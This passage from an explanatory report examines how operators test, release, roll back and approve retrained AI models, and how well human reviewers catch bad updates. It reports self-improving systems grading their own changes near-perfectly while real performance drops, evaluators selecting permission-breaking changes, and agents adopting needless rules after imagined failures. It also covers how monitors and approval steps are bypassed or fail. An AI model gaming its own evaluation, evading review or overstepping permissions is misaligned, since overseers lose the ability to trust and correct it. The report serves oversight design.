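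*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a language model that repeatedly redesigned a classifier. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and these were tested on the same 2,000 cases to decide which to keep. The usual practice of keeping the best-scoring change led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, almost a fifth of the changes accepted. The paper's method, REUSE, accepted no false improvements and achieved almost the same true improvement (7.02 percentage points against 7.04). It accepted about three changes per run instead of 13, as most of the extra changes had contributed little.

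REUSE does well partly because it uses most of its error budget early, when large gains are still available. Suppose a candidate and the current system get different results on 200 cases. Under REUSE's formula, the candidate has to do better on just over 120 of them in the first round, and on more than 150 in round 50 if three changes have been accepted by then. The test set is still usable at that point, but only for detecting large improvements.

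How much this matters in practice is less clear. Sun and colleagues note that repeated use of public benchmarks has often caused less overfitting than theory predicts. In their own experiment, testing on the fixed cases overstated the usual method's final gain by only 0.43 points. Dividing the error budget equally also produced no false improvements, even though it ignores how later candidates adapt to earlier results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from that adaptation. The risk is lower for a team that tests one retrained model a month than for software that tests eight a minute.

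Fresh test data solves the problem more directly. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes software that sorts content by quality for a company, tests each monthly candidate on the following month's data. The candidate cannot have learned from those cases, and they reflect current conditions. This method delays the test by a month, plus the time it takes to get labels. New data also cannot show whether the model has forgotten how to handle cases that did not occur that month, so a fixed test set is still useful.

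Lonkar's rule requires the operator to freeze the candidate and then draw unused test cases. If anyone adjusts the candidate after seeing the results, the operator must draw new cases. The rule also covers systems whose output has no single right answer, such as summaries of letters. Software often grades these outputs, and a candidate may have learned to write in a style that the software overrates. For each candidate, the operator therefore compares the software's grades with those of a trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample.

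In Lonkar's simulation, the grading software overrated every candidate by 25 points. Without the comparison, the system accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten candidates each, but it accepted none when the comparison was used. When the comparison sample was unrepresentative and revealed only 5 points of the 25-point error, the system accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign.

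These guarantees need a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, the first candidate requires about 85,000 graded cases for each measure, four-fifths of them to check the grading software. The hundredth candidate requires about 232,000. AEGIS had 4,067 test patients. The calculation is deliberately cautious, and Lonkar has not tried the rule on a working system. A hospital or a small company could follow the same sequence (freeze, draw new cases, test once) but would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

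### Shadow running, limited release and rollback

Operators cannot tell from past cases how a retrained model will perform on live traffic, so careful operators release it in stages. Before a limited (canary) release, they can use shadow running, where the new model processes live cases while the current model still makes every decision.

Shadow running is usually the faster way to detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose the current model handles 4,000 cases a week and is wrong in 10% of them, while the candidate is wrong in 12%. If one model is right and the other wrong in 6% of cases, about 930 labelled cases give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A shadow run collects them in less than two days, plus the wait for labels. A limited release to 5% of cases collects only 200 a week. Because it cannot compare the two models on the same case, it needs about 1,700 cases for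 the same chance, which takes more than eight weeks.

But shadow running cannot show the effects of the candidate's own decisions. If the current model blocks a payment that the candidate would have allowed, nobody finds out whether the payment was honest. Shadow running also cannot show how nurses respond to a new pattern of alarms. A limited release can reveal these things, as well as crashes and overload, but it causes some real mistakes. In the example, the eight weeks would cause about 34 more errors than the current model would have made on the same cases, whereas a full release would cause 80 more every week.

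When an AI agent is tried on a small share of traffic, Lonkar suggests also restricting the tools it may use, the data it may reach, the number of actions it may take and the length of the trial. The operator should write down beforehand the conditions for stopping the trial and name somebody with the authority to stop it. The candidate must not change during the trial, because otherwise the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests. If the software checks the results every day, it needs a method that allows for repeated checking, like those for drift warnings.

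Automatic rollback needs preparation. *The Frontier Must Grow* describes a design in which each release carries a record of the one it came from, and a single command puts that earlier release back into service. If there is no earlier release, the software rejects the command. Restoring the model file may not be enough if the new version has reorganised a database or an agent's stored memory in a way the old version can't read. Lonkar therefore recommends keeping a copy of that data along with the old settings and tool versions, and rehearsing the recovery. The old model may also perform poorly if conditions have changed since its training, which may be why the operator retrained it.

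Rolling back to the old model does not undo the effects of the new one, such as payments made, letters sent or patients sent home from hospital on its advice. The operator has to find the people affected and correct each case where that is still possible, which requires a record of which version made each decision. The cases that the bad version handled may also have entered the training data with wrong labels, and the operator has to remove them before the next retraining. When an action cannot be reversed, a quick rollback only limits how many people it affects, so the operator should identify such actions before the release and prevent the candidate from taking them until the trial is over.

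## Which decisions are kept for a person

A retrained model that has passed its acceptance test can still do harm, and a person who reviews it before release may notice what the test missed. But review takes staff time and delays good updates, so operators have to choose which changes to review.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule illustrates the choice. An operator should require approval when

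p × L × d > cost of review and delay

where p is the chance that a change which passed its tests is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 2%, L is $500,000, and review and delay together cost $2,500 per change. Without review, the expected loss is $10,000 per change. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful changes saves an average of $5,000 per change, which is more than the review and delay cost. A reviewer who catches 10% saves only $1,000, so the operator would do better to release changes without review. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 25%.

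A reviewer can add less as the tests improve. If p falls to 0.5%, even a reviewer who catches every bad update only breaks even. And d is likely to be low if the reviewer sees only the test results, because the change has already passed those tests. The costs should also include good updates that the reviewer rejects.

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 million costs $2,000 on average, which is less than the review costs, but a company that could not survive the loss should still pay for the review. Dai and colleagues argue that expected performance is a weak guide wherever rare events cause most of the harm. This is a good reason to reserve some categories of decisions for people without any calculation.

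### Severity, reversibility and reach

Canada's federal government uses such categories. As it stood in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had four impact levels. Level I covered decisions with little or no impact, whose effects were usually reversible and brief. Level IV covered decisions with very high impacts that were often irreversible and permanent. Software could decide alone at levels I and II, but a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. A department also needed its deputy head's approval to run a level III system and the Treasury Board's approval to run a level IV system. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which assigns the level, still takes the duration and reversibility of effects into account.

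These levels rate the decisions a system makes about people. For an update to the system, reviewers must also ask how many people it reaches. A mistaken $5 fee is trivial and easy to refund, but if a retrained model charges it to a million customers, the total is $5 million.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys programming agents that revise their own notes, tools and control software. It makes the strictness of approval depend on an update's "blast radius", meaning how much a faulty version could affect. An agent can store a fact about one project with little review if it checks the fact again before using it. A change to the control software affects every later task, so it may need wider tests and a way to undo it. Products differ in whether the user must approve updates first. Google's Gemini CLI applies the notes and skills it has extracted only after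 the user approves them, while Anthropic's Claude Code saves notes directly and lets the user inspect and edit them afterwards.

A change that is easier to reverse has a smaller L. If a limited trial and a quick rollback hold the loss to $50,000, the average loss per release is $1,000, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth $2,500. But a change can become harder to reverse the longer it stays in place. Zhou and colleagues describe agents whose performance declined as they accumulated skills. Removing the original harmful skills restored only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors.

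Physical effects are even harder to undo. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power-grid controller that slowly loses its safety margin while its everyday performance improves. Restoring the old controller does not stop a chain of failures that has already begun. For each type of change, an operator should estimate how long a rollback would still work, and treat the change as irreversible if the harm would probably take longer than that to appear.

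### Novelty and the time available

Novel changes are riskier because the tests depend on past cases that may not resemble them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, such as a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. In a retraining loop, the atypical case would be a new type of input or the first data from another hospital.

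The framework also describes the approval settings of CodeBuddy, a programming agent used by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a system command can be permanent for a project or a command. Commands can do far more damage than edits, but the permission can last longer probably because engineers would otherwise approve the same harmless commands all day and stop reading them. To compensate, Tencent uses a monitor that can require fresh approval, for example when a later version of a permanently approved command for downloading documentation also writes an unexpected file.

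When a decision cannot wait for a person, a person can often make it in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose case IMDA also reports, has an agent that runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Protected hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director can then consider one decision carefully each month instead of rushing through hundreds. Nobody can approve a card payment in 100 milliseconds, but a card issuer can have people approve the score cut-offs beforehand.

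### Tightening and loosening

The need for a person's approval can also depend on whether a change tightens or loosens a system's limits. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software for running AI agents. The software may tighten its own limits automatically, but a person must approve any loosening. It also gives each proposed action a risk score, then allows the action, notifies somebody or blocks it.

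The program that proposes changes to these limits can express only a few kinds of change, such as a new cut-off or a newly blocked category, and cannot refer to the tests its proposals must pass. A fixed procedure determines whether a proposal tightens or loosens the limits, regardless of how the program describes it. The software also compares the proposal's predicted effect on past cases with its measured effect, and discards the proposal if the two don't match. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the cut-off for notifying people from 0.80 to 0.59 after some near misses. The change passed its tests and took effect without anyone's approval.

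This limits a faulty or compromised proposer to making the system more cautious, but too much caution also does harm. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the new cut-off would raise the share of actions that trigger at least a notification from 20% to 41%. People would have about twice as many actions to read about and might catch fewer of the real problems, which would lower d in the approval rule.

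For a card issuer, the harm falls on customers. If the issuer handles 100,000 legitimate payments a day and each automatic tightening makes it refuse another 0.2% of them, then after five tightenings it refuses 1,000 a day, without a person having approved any of the changes.

Soni's design offers honest customers some protection, because each proposal must also do well against the existing policy on replayed cases, but only as far as those cases include people like them. In an earlier test on three sets of held-out cases, automatic tuning cut the share of missed detections from 50%, 58% and 67% to zero, with no false alarms. Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own test suite.

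Software can tighten its limits in response to problems that never happened. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nonexistent failures led agents to adopt lasting rules in 15 of 60 runs.

Many changes tighten a system in some ways and loosen it in others. A retrained fraud model refuses some payments that the old model allowed and allows some that the old model refused. A lower cut-off for sepsis alarms finds more patients but interrupts nurses more often. Treating every mixed change as a loosening is cautious, but then almost every retrained model needs a person's approval, and a rule that requires approval only for loosening saves little work.

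Soni's later design for improving a model's abilities relies on five automatic conditions rather than a person's approval. They include a verified gain in correct answers, fresh test cases and the ability to undo the change in one step. In one run, the system adopted a new strategy that raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. A person must therefore approve a slightly looser cut-off, but a new way of solving problems can go into use without approval, even though it could change the system's behaviour far more.

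A better version of the asymmetric rule would let software tighten its limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after, say, a week unless a person confirmed it. The rule would also cap the total number of honest customers that automatic tightening may affect, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

### Who may approve a change

Gong and colleagues argue that the authority to approve a lasting update should be separate from the ability to propose one, which leaves a system fewer opportunities to certify its own changes. Whoever approves also needs to know that selection can make a system more dangerous even if nobody intends it. Elsewhere in their survey, Gong and colleagues propose a measure of this effect:

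selection shift = average risk of the accepted changes − average risk of the proposed changes

Suppose an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and another that does so in 30%. If the evaluator rewards completed tasks and ignores broken permissions, it may pick the second every time, because breaking permissions helps to complete tasks. Harmful actions would then occur in 30% of cases, compared with an average of 20% if the changes were chosen at random. An operator can detect this only by keeping the rejected changes and testing them too.

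A system that controls the evaluation of its own proposed changes can produce this bias without limit. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which systems gave their own changes near-perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or got worse. Adding an external audit that could accept or reject each change improved results for six models. Using a different model as the judge may not be enough because, as Gong and colleagues point out, two models trained on similar data can share blind spots.

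Changes to monitors and tests need the strictest approval because a weakened test lets through more harmful models at every later release, and the figures that would reveal the problem come from the test itself. A single harmful model is only one mistake, which the monitor may catch. Suppose a revised test raises p, the chance that a release is harmful, from 2% to 4% over the next 50 releases. If L, the loss from a harmful release, is $500,000, the extra loss before any review averages 50 × 2% × $500,000 = $500,000, compared with an average loss of $10,000 for an ordinary release.

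Gong and colleagues want such changes to stay under an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. In practice, the account that runs the retraining should have no permission to edit the tests, the monitors or the list of approvers. The reviewer also needs different evidence than for an ordinary release. One useful check is to run the old and new tests on the same saved models and examine every model that passes one but fails the other. If the new test passes models that the old one rejected, somebody should be able to explain why.

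Akhtyamov's simulated lender relabels past cases after a new legal interpretation. Such relabelling also changes the test, so a second person should check the relabelling code before the software uses it.

### Autonomy earned and lost by record

An operator can also begin with close supervision and relax it as the system builds a good record. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose doing this separately for each skill of an AI agent. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next tier its outputs can affect the outside world, but only after a person approves them. At the highest tier it acts alone under monitoring, and people handle exceptions.

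Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate over a window of consecutive outputs:

correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

Before a promotion, the correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically if the correction rate crosses a second limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

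Suppose each window has 50 outputs, the limit is 10%, and people correct 12, 9, 7 and 4 outputs in four successive windows. The correction rate falls from 24% to 8%, so a manager may promote the skill. The evidence is thin, because four corrections in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Taken literally, the demand for improvement also bars promotion for an agent that has needed no corrections in any window, because its rate cannot fall below zero.

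Careless reviewers are a bigger problem. If 16% of the outputs are wrong and the reviewer notices half of the errors, the recorded rate is also 8%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend planting known errors from time to time. IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, so a rate that would give an agent more freedom under Weber and Taneja's scheme should prompt an audit of its supervisors under IMDA's. An operator needs the planted errors to tell which explanation is right.

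Promotion to the highest tier also makes the correction rate less reliable. Once people look only at exceptions, most errors go uncorrected, so the rate falls even if the agent has not improved. This makes automatic demotion less likely just when the agent has the most freedom. People need to keep checking a random sample, as in Deng's procedure for fraud decisions. Weber and Taneja's pilot examined answer quality rather than promotion, so it did not test any of this. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and one language model graded another's answers.

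A track record is much less informative about model releases, because there are few of them. If an operator releases one model a month and all 12 in a year prove harmless, the true share of harmful releases could still be as high as 22%. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 2% takes 149 harmless releases in a row, or more than 12 years. An operator can use a track record to justify giving autonomy to an agent that drafts hundreds of letters a week, but for a monthly retraining loop has to rely on tests and on limiting the damage from each release.

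### Approval settings in a commercial tool

DataRobot sells software for building and running models, and its manual shows how some of these ideas work in a product. DataRobot's *Retraining* describes policies that start retraining on a schedule, when accuracy declines or when the data drift. The operator chooses what happens to the new model:

- By default, the software adds it as a challenger, which the team can compare with the current model.
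- The software can request an immediate replacement, which may need approval first.
- It can simply save the model.

In every case, the software notifies the owners. Automatic replacement is meant for frequent, for example daily, updates.

Separate rules determine whether a replacement needs approval. According to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, an administrator selects the events that need review, such as replacing a model or deleting monitoring data, and the importance levels the rule covers. The administrator can also name reviewers, set reminders at intervals from 12 hours to 7 days, and choose what happens if nobody responds, such as having the software cancel a replacement that hasn't been reviewed within a week.

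Separating the proposer from the approver does not guarantee a review. DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow* explains that nobody can create and approve a deployment from the same account. But the creator also chooses the deployment's importance level, from low to critical. If the organisation reviews only critical deployments, a creator who picks "moderate" avoids the review. An administrator can prevent this by requiring approval at every level, at least for new deployments. A new deployment can also make predictions while it waits for approval, although the manual advises users to contact an administrator first.

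Custom retraining code and approval policies also deserve protection. The code can override the action that the operator chose for the new model, so whoever edits it may change how the model is handled. If an administrator deletes an approval policy, the software applies the policy's automatic action to everything still waiting for review, so a second person should approve any change to the approval rules.

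Dataiku's *Deployment Governance policies* include one setting that blocks unapproved models and another that only warns the user and asks for confirmation. The second setting leaves the decision with the person who wants to deploy the model.

Approval should also apply to one exact version. Soni's agents cannot act without a digital token that is valid for one specified action and then expires. An exhaustive check of a simplified model with 291 possible states found no way around this requirement, and the checker detected a fault that Soni deliberately introduced into the model. For a retrained model, the equivalent is an approval that names the model file and its settings and lapses if either changes.

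### When nobody answers

An escalation needs a named owner, a deadline, a second contact and a fallback. The operator can work out the deadline from how fast the harm grows. Suppose a failing fraud model costs a card issuer an extra $2,000 an hour, and the issuer will accept a loss of $10,000. The issuer then has five hours after the warning to reach a safe state. The head of fraud analytics might have two hours to respond and a deputy the next two, which leaves an hour for the software to switch to the fallback. The shortest reminder interval in DataRobot's approval settings is 12 hours, which suits a routine release but would be too slow here.

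If the two contacts each answer nine escalations in ten on time, and their absences are unrelated, both will miss one in a hundred. But a public holiday or a broken messaging system can make both unreachable at once, so the second contact should work a different shift or be reachable by a different channel. With one escalation a week, the fallback would start only about once every two years, so the team has to rehearse it.

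Policies differ on what should happen when no one responds to an approval request. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when supervisors can't be reached or when no approval rule covers what an agent is trying to do. An older version of PDQ's *Approval Policy*, for software that installs program updates, includes the opposite option, under which a new version counts as approved once a set time has passed. That can be sensible for security updates, where delay leaves computers exposed. Under the same rule, a retrained model would be approved unless someone objected in time, so the person would be on the loop (able to intervene) rather than in the loop (required to approve).

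Refusing by default settles what happens to the candidate. It does not settle what to do with a current model that is already failing. The operator has three main options:

| Fallback | When it fits | Card issuer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | It still meets its limits and only the candidate is in doubt | Cancel the replacement and go on as before | Customers wait longer for a real improvement |
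| Restrict the model | It fails on some cases, or its riskiest actions are separable | Send large foreign payments to investigators | It needs enough staff and a correct diagnosis |
| Stop the model | A simpler method would do less harm | Use only the hand-written rules | The operator loses everything the model did well |

Stopping a failing model can be the worst choice, even when it looks like the safest. The failing fraud model loses an extra $2,000 an hour, or $48,000 a day. If restricting it would cut the extra loss to $20,000 a day, and stopping it and relying on hand-written rules alone would raise the loss to $70,000, the issuer should restrict the model and keep it running. A sepsis model that misses most patients with sepsis should be stopped, because nurses may assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have it, and the hospital's ordinary warning scores would serve them better.

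The operator has to make this comparison before the emergency. Dai and colleagues describe a fallback as a way of operating that is designed in advance, rather than a response that people improvise. In their example of automated stock ordering, when something goes wrong, the software switches to a simple rule that orders enough to bring stock back to a fixed level. Each time, it records the state of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason, so that people can later judge whether the switch was right.

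The software may switch to a fallback without permission, but a person should decide when to switch back. A measurement can return to normal while the fault remains, because the restricted model no longer receives the cases that exposed it. Weber and Taneja apply the same principle to a demoted skill, which has to pass the full promotion test again and receive new human authorisation.

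## How well people review alarms and updates

A person who answers warnings or approves releases is part of the retraining loop and has an error rate, just as the drift detector and the acceptance test do. Reviewers can be measured by the share of harmful changes they refuse and the share of good changes they refuse. A reviewer who refuses 12 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 good ones is useful, but one who refuses 12 of 20 of each does no better than chance at telling them apart.

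Hardly anyone has measured how well people review retrained models before approving them. *A Workflow-Oriented Framework for Asynchronous Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a person ordered the retraining of a ship-detection model and approved the new version once its results were good enough. In *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, a reviewer compares each candidate with the current model and the fallback, and the software records who approved the release. Both papers describe where the approval step goes but don't measure how often the approver is wrong. *VeriPhy* (2026), on AI that models the physical world, comes closest to measuring this. It proposes, as future work, to mix bad updates in with real ones and count how many the reviewers catch that the automatic check would have missed.

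The available figures on human review come from programmers supervising AI agents and doctors using diagnostic software. Much of the theory comes from research on factories and cockpits.

### What reviewers catch

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automatic check) blocks risky commands instead. Anthropic compared the two by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

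Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers caught only 6, or about 5% (given chance variation, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%). This less prominent figure matters more for retraining, because reviewers of retrained models also see only candidates that have already passed the automatic tests. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if human and software errors had been unrelated, so the commands that fooled the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

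In the earlier example of an approval rule, a reviewer with a 5% catch rate would save $500 per change, a fifth of what review and delay cost.

The experiment shows that a quick approval can provide little protection, but 5% is not a reliable estimate for release managers. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine requests, whereas a manager who approves one model a month can spend a morning reviewing it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and it does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands.

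A smaller study is closer to a release review because the reviewers examined finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on Python tasks. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

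Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how attentive people feel, what they visibly do, and whether their checking could reveal a fault. An approval log records only what people visibly do. It may show that a manager spent twenty minutes on the test report and opened every chart. But if the new model does worse only on patients from one hospital, and no chart separates results by hospital, the manager could not have found the fault that way.

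### Fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because testers who click quickly see more requests, and so make up more of the later results.

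In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this is little evidence by itself of how well they review them, because most commands are harmless. A more revealing figure is the 62% of users who have at some point bypassed the permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. If operators send people too many requests, people may stop reviewing them altogether.

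Frequent false alarms wear people out in a similar way. The people on call may leave warnings unread, as staff did at the trading firm Knight Capital. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for review that has become reflexive, and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. Meanwhile, the team's statistics may look excellent because every warning is acknowledged on time.

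*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. Each referral uses up attention that the next one needs, so the second guard is not necessarily safer, though most people would say it is. The same problem probably affects on-call engineers and people who review daily releases, but approving one model a month doesn't tire anyone in this way.

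### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. In a retraining loop, each candidate model comes with such a recommendation, because the software has already tested it and reported a pass.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They then showed the physicians an AI system's answer to each question, with its sources, and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

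In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where none seemed to. The numbers are small, and the sources may have looked most convincing on the hardest questions. Still, a release report full of favourable charts could easily affect a reviewer in the same way.

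The published counts also imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians would therefore have done better by always accepting its answer than they did by using their judgement. A physician who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have reached 94%, so reviewers could have improved on the AI's accuracy but did not. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

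Advice can also leave experts worse off. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 560 assisted assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important 25% cut-off 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but that denominator includes all the assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% understates how susceptible the experts were to wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

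### Losing track of the system

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its work. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with examples from aircraft.

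Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Software therefore has to monitor the display and raise the alarm, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarm system broke. Requiring people to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

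Reviewing an alarm well requires situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. Plant operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time. Psychologists call the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In an experiment with an automated navigation task, people with poorer awareness took longer to decide what to do after the automation failed. They had probably lost awareness mainly because they had switched from actively working on the task to passively receiving information. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

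Retraining may make this worse. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. If a hospital's blood-pressure monitors slowly go out of calibration, each retrained model can adapt to the faulty readings, so accuracy may stay steady while the fault grows. A reviewer who compares each candidate only with the current model would see nothing unusual, so the test report should also show how each candidate compares with the fixed references.

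### Losing the skill

Bainbridge also warned that the operators monitoring plants in 1983 had skills from once running them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. The best recent evidence on this is mixed. It comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software. After the introduction, the doctors had the software on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. That share fell to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

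The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before anyone used AI. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software made up for, but a heavier workload or different patients could equally have lowered the rate in all examinations.

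Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7%, 31.5% and 30.0% of examinations respectively, so there was no sign of a lasting loss of skill. This result is less certain for the six experienced doctors, for whom the data do not rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

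Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software, but that would not help an operator whose reviewers work with automated test reports all year. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to judging models, since spotting polyps is a visual skill that doctors use many times a day.

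### Countermeasures and their evidence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up these problems in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It lists many remedies from research on automation but, as a position paper, does not test them. The evidence for individual remedies varies considerably.

**Fewer and better-ranked requests** have the most support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. An operator who compares systems on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

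People also seem to review large decisions more carefully than small ones. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Many of those users probably changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but they are at least reading the plans. This suggests that, for a retraining loop, one substantial review of a release would work better than separate approvals for the data, the training run, the settings and the rollout.

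*VeriPhy* proposes showing reviewers only the updates that barely passed the automatic check. This saves effort, but reviewers would miss any harmful update that passed comfortably, such as one with a fault the tests don't measure. They should therefore also see a random sample of the updates that passed comfortably.

**Planted test cases** are the most direct way to measure how well someone reviews updates. An operator can deliberately make harmful candidate models, for example by training one on data that leaves out one group of patients, and mix them with good ones. The planted models must pass the acceptance test, because otherwise the exercise only measures whether people can spot what the software already stops. The release system must also be unable to deploy them.

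The planted faults need to be clear-cut, because nobody can score a reviewer against an answer that experts dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The exercise also needs enough cases, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. A team that releases only one model a month would therefore have to run the exercise separately, on saved models, and pool several reviewers' results.

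Bainbridge argued against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep the people monitoring it alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted cases could pose a similar risk. The operator can reduce it by telling reviewers that planted cases exist, revealing each one afterwards and leaving them out of the real system's record.

**Independent judgement before seeing the advice** may reduce automation bias, but it doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all recorded their own answer first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have given up more otherwise. Before opening the test results, a release manager could write down which groups the retraining might have harmed and what result would justify a refusal. That would at least produce a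 check aimed at this particular change, a step many participants in the coding study never took.

**Better explanations** have helped reviewers less than hoped. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so judging the display by user satisfaction would have been misleading.

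**Rotation and breaks** might counter the decline in catch rate that Anthropic measured over a session, but the experiment did not test whether a fresh reviewer restores the rate. They make sense for people who answer warnings all day. For monthly releases, frequent rotation could do harm, because each new reviewer would know less about the model's history.

Bainbridge suggested that operators practice without the automation by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by training on a simulator if that is impractical. She reasoned that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least experience of failure. A team could diagnose an old incident from the raw data twice a year, with the automatic diagnosis hidden. Neither of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such practice works.

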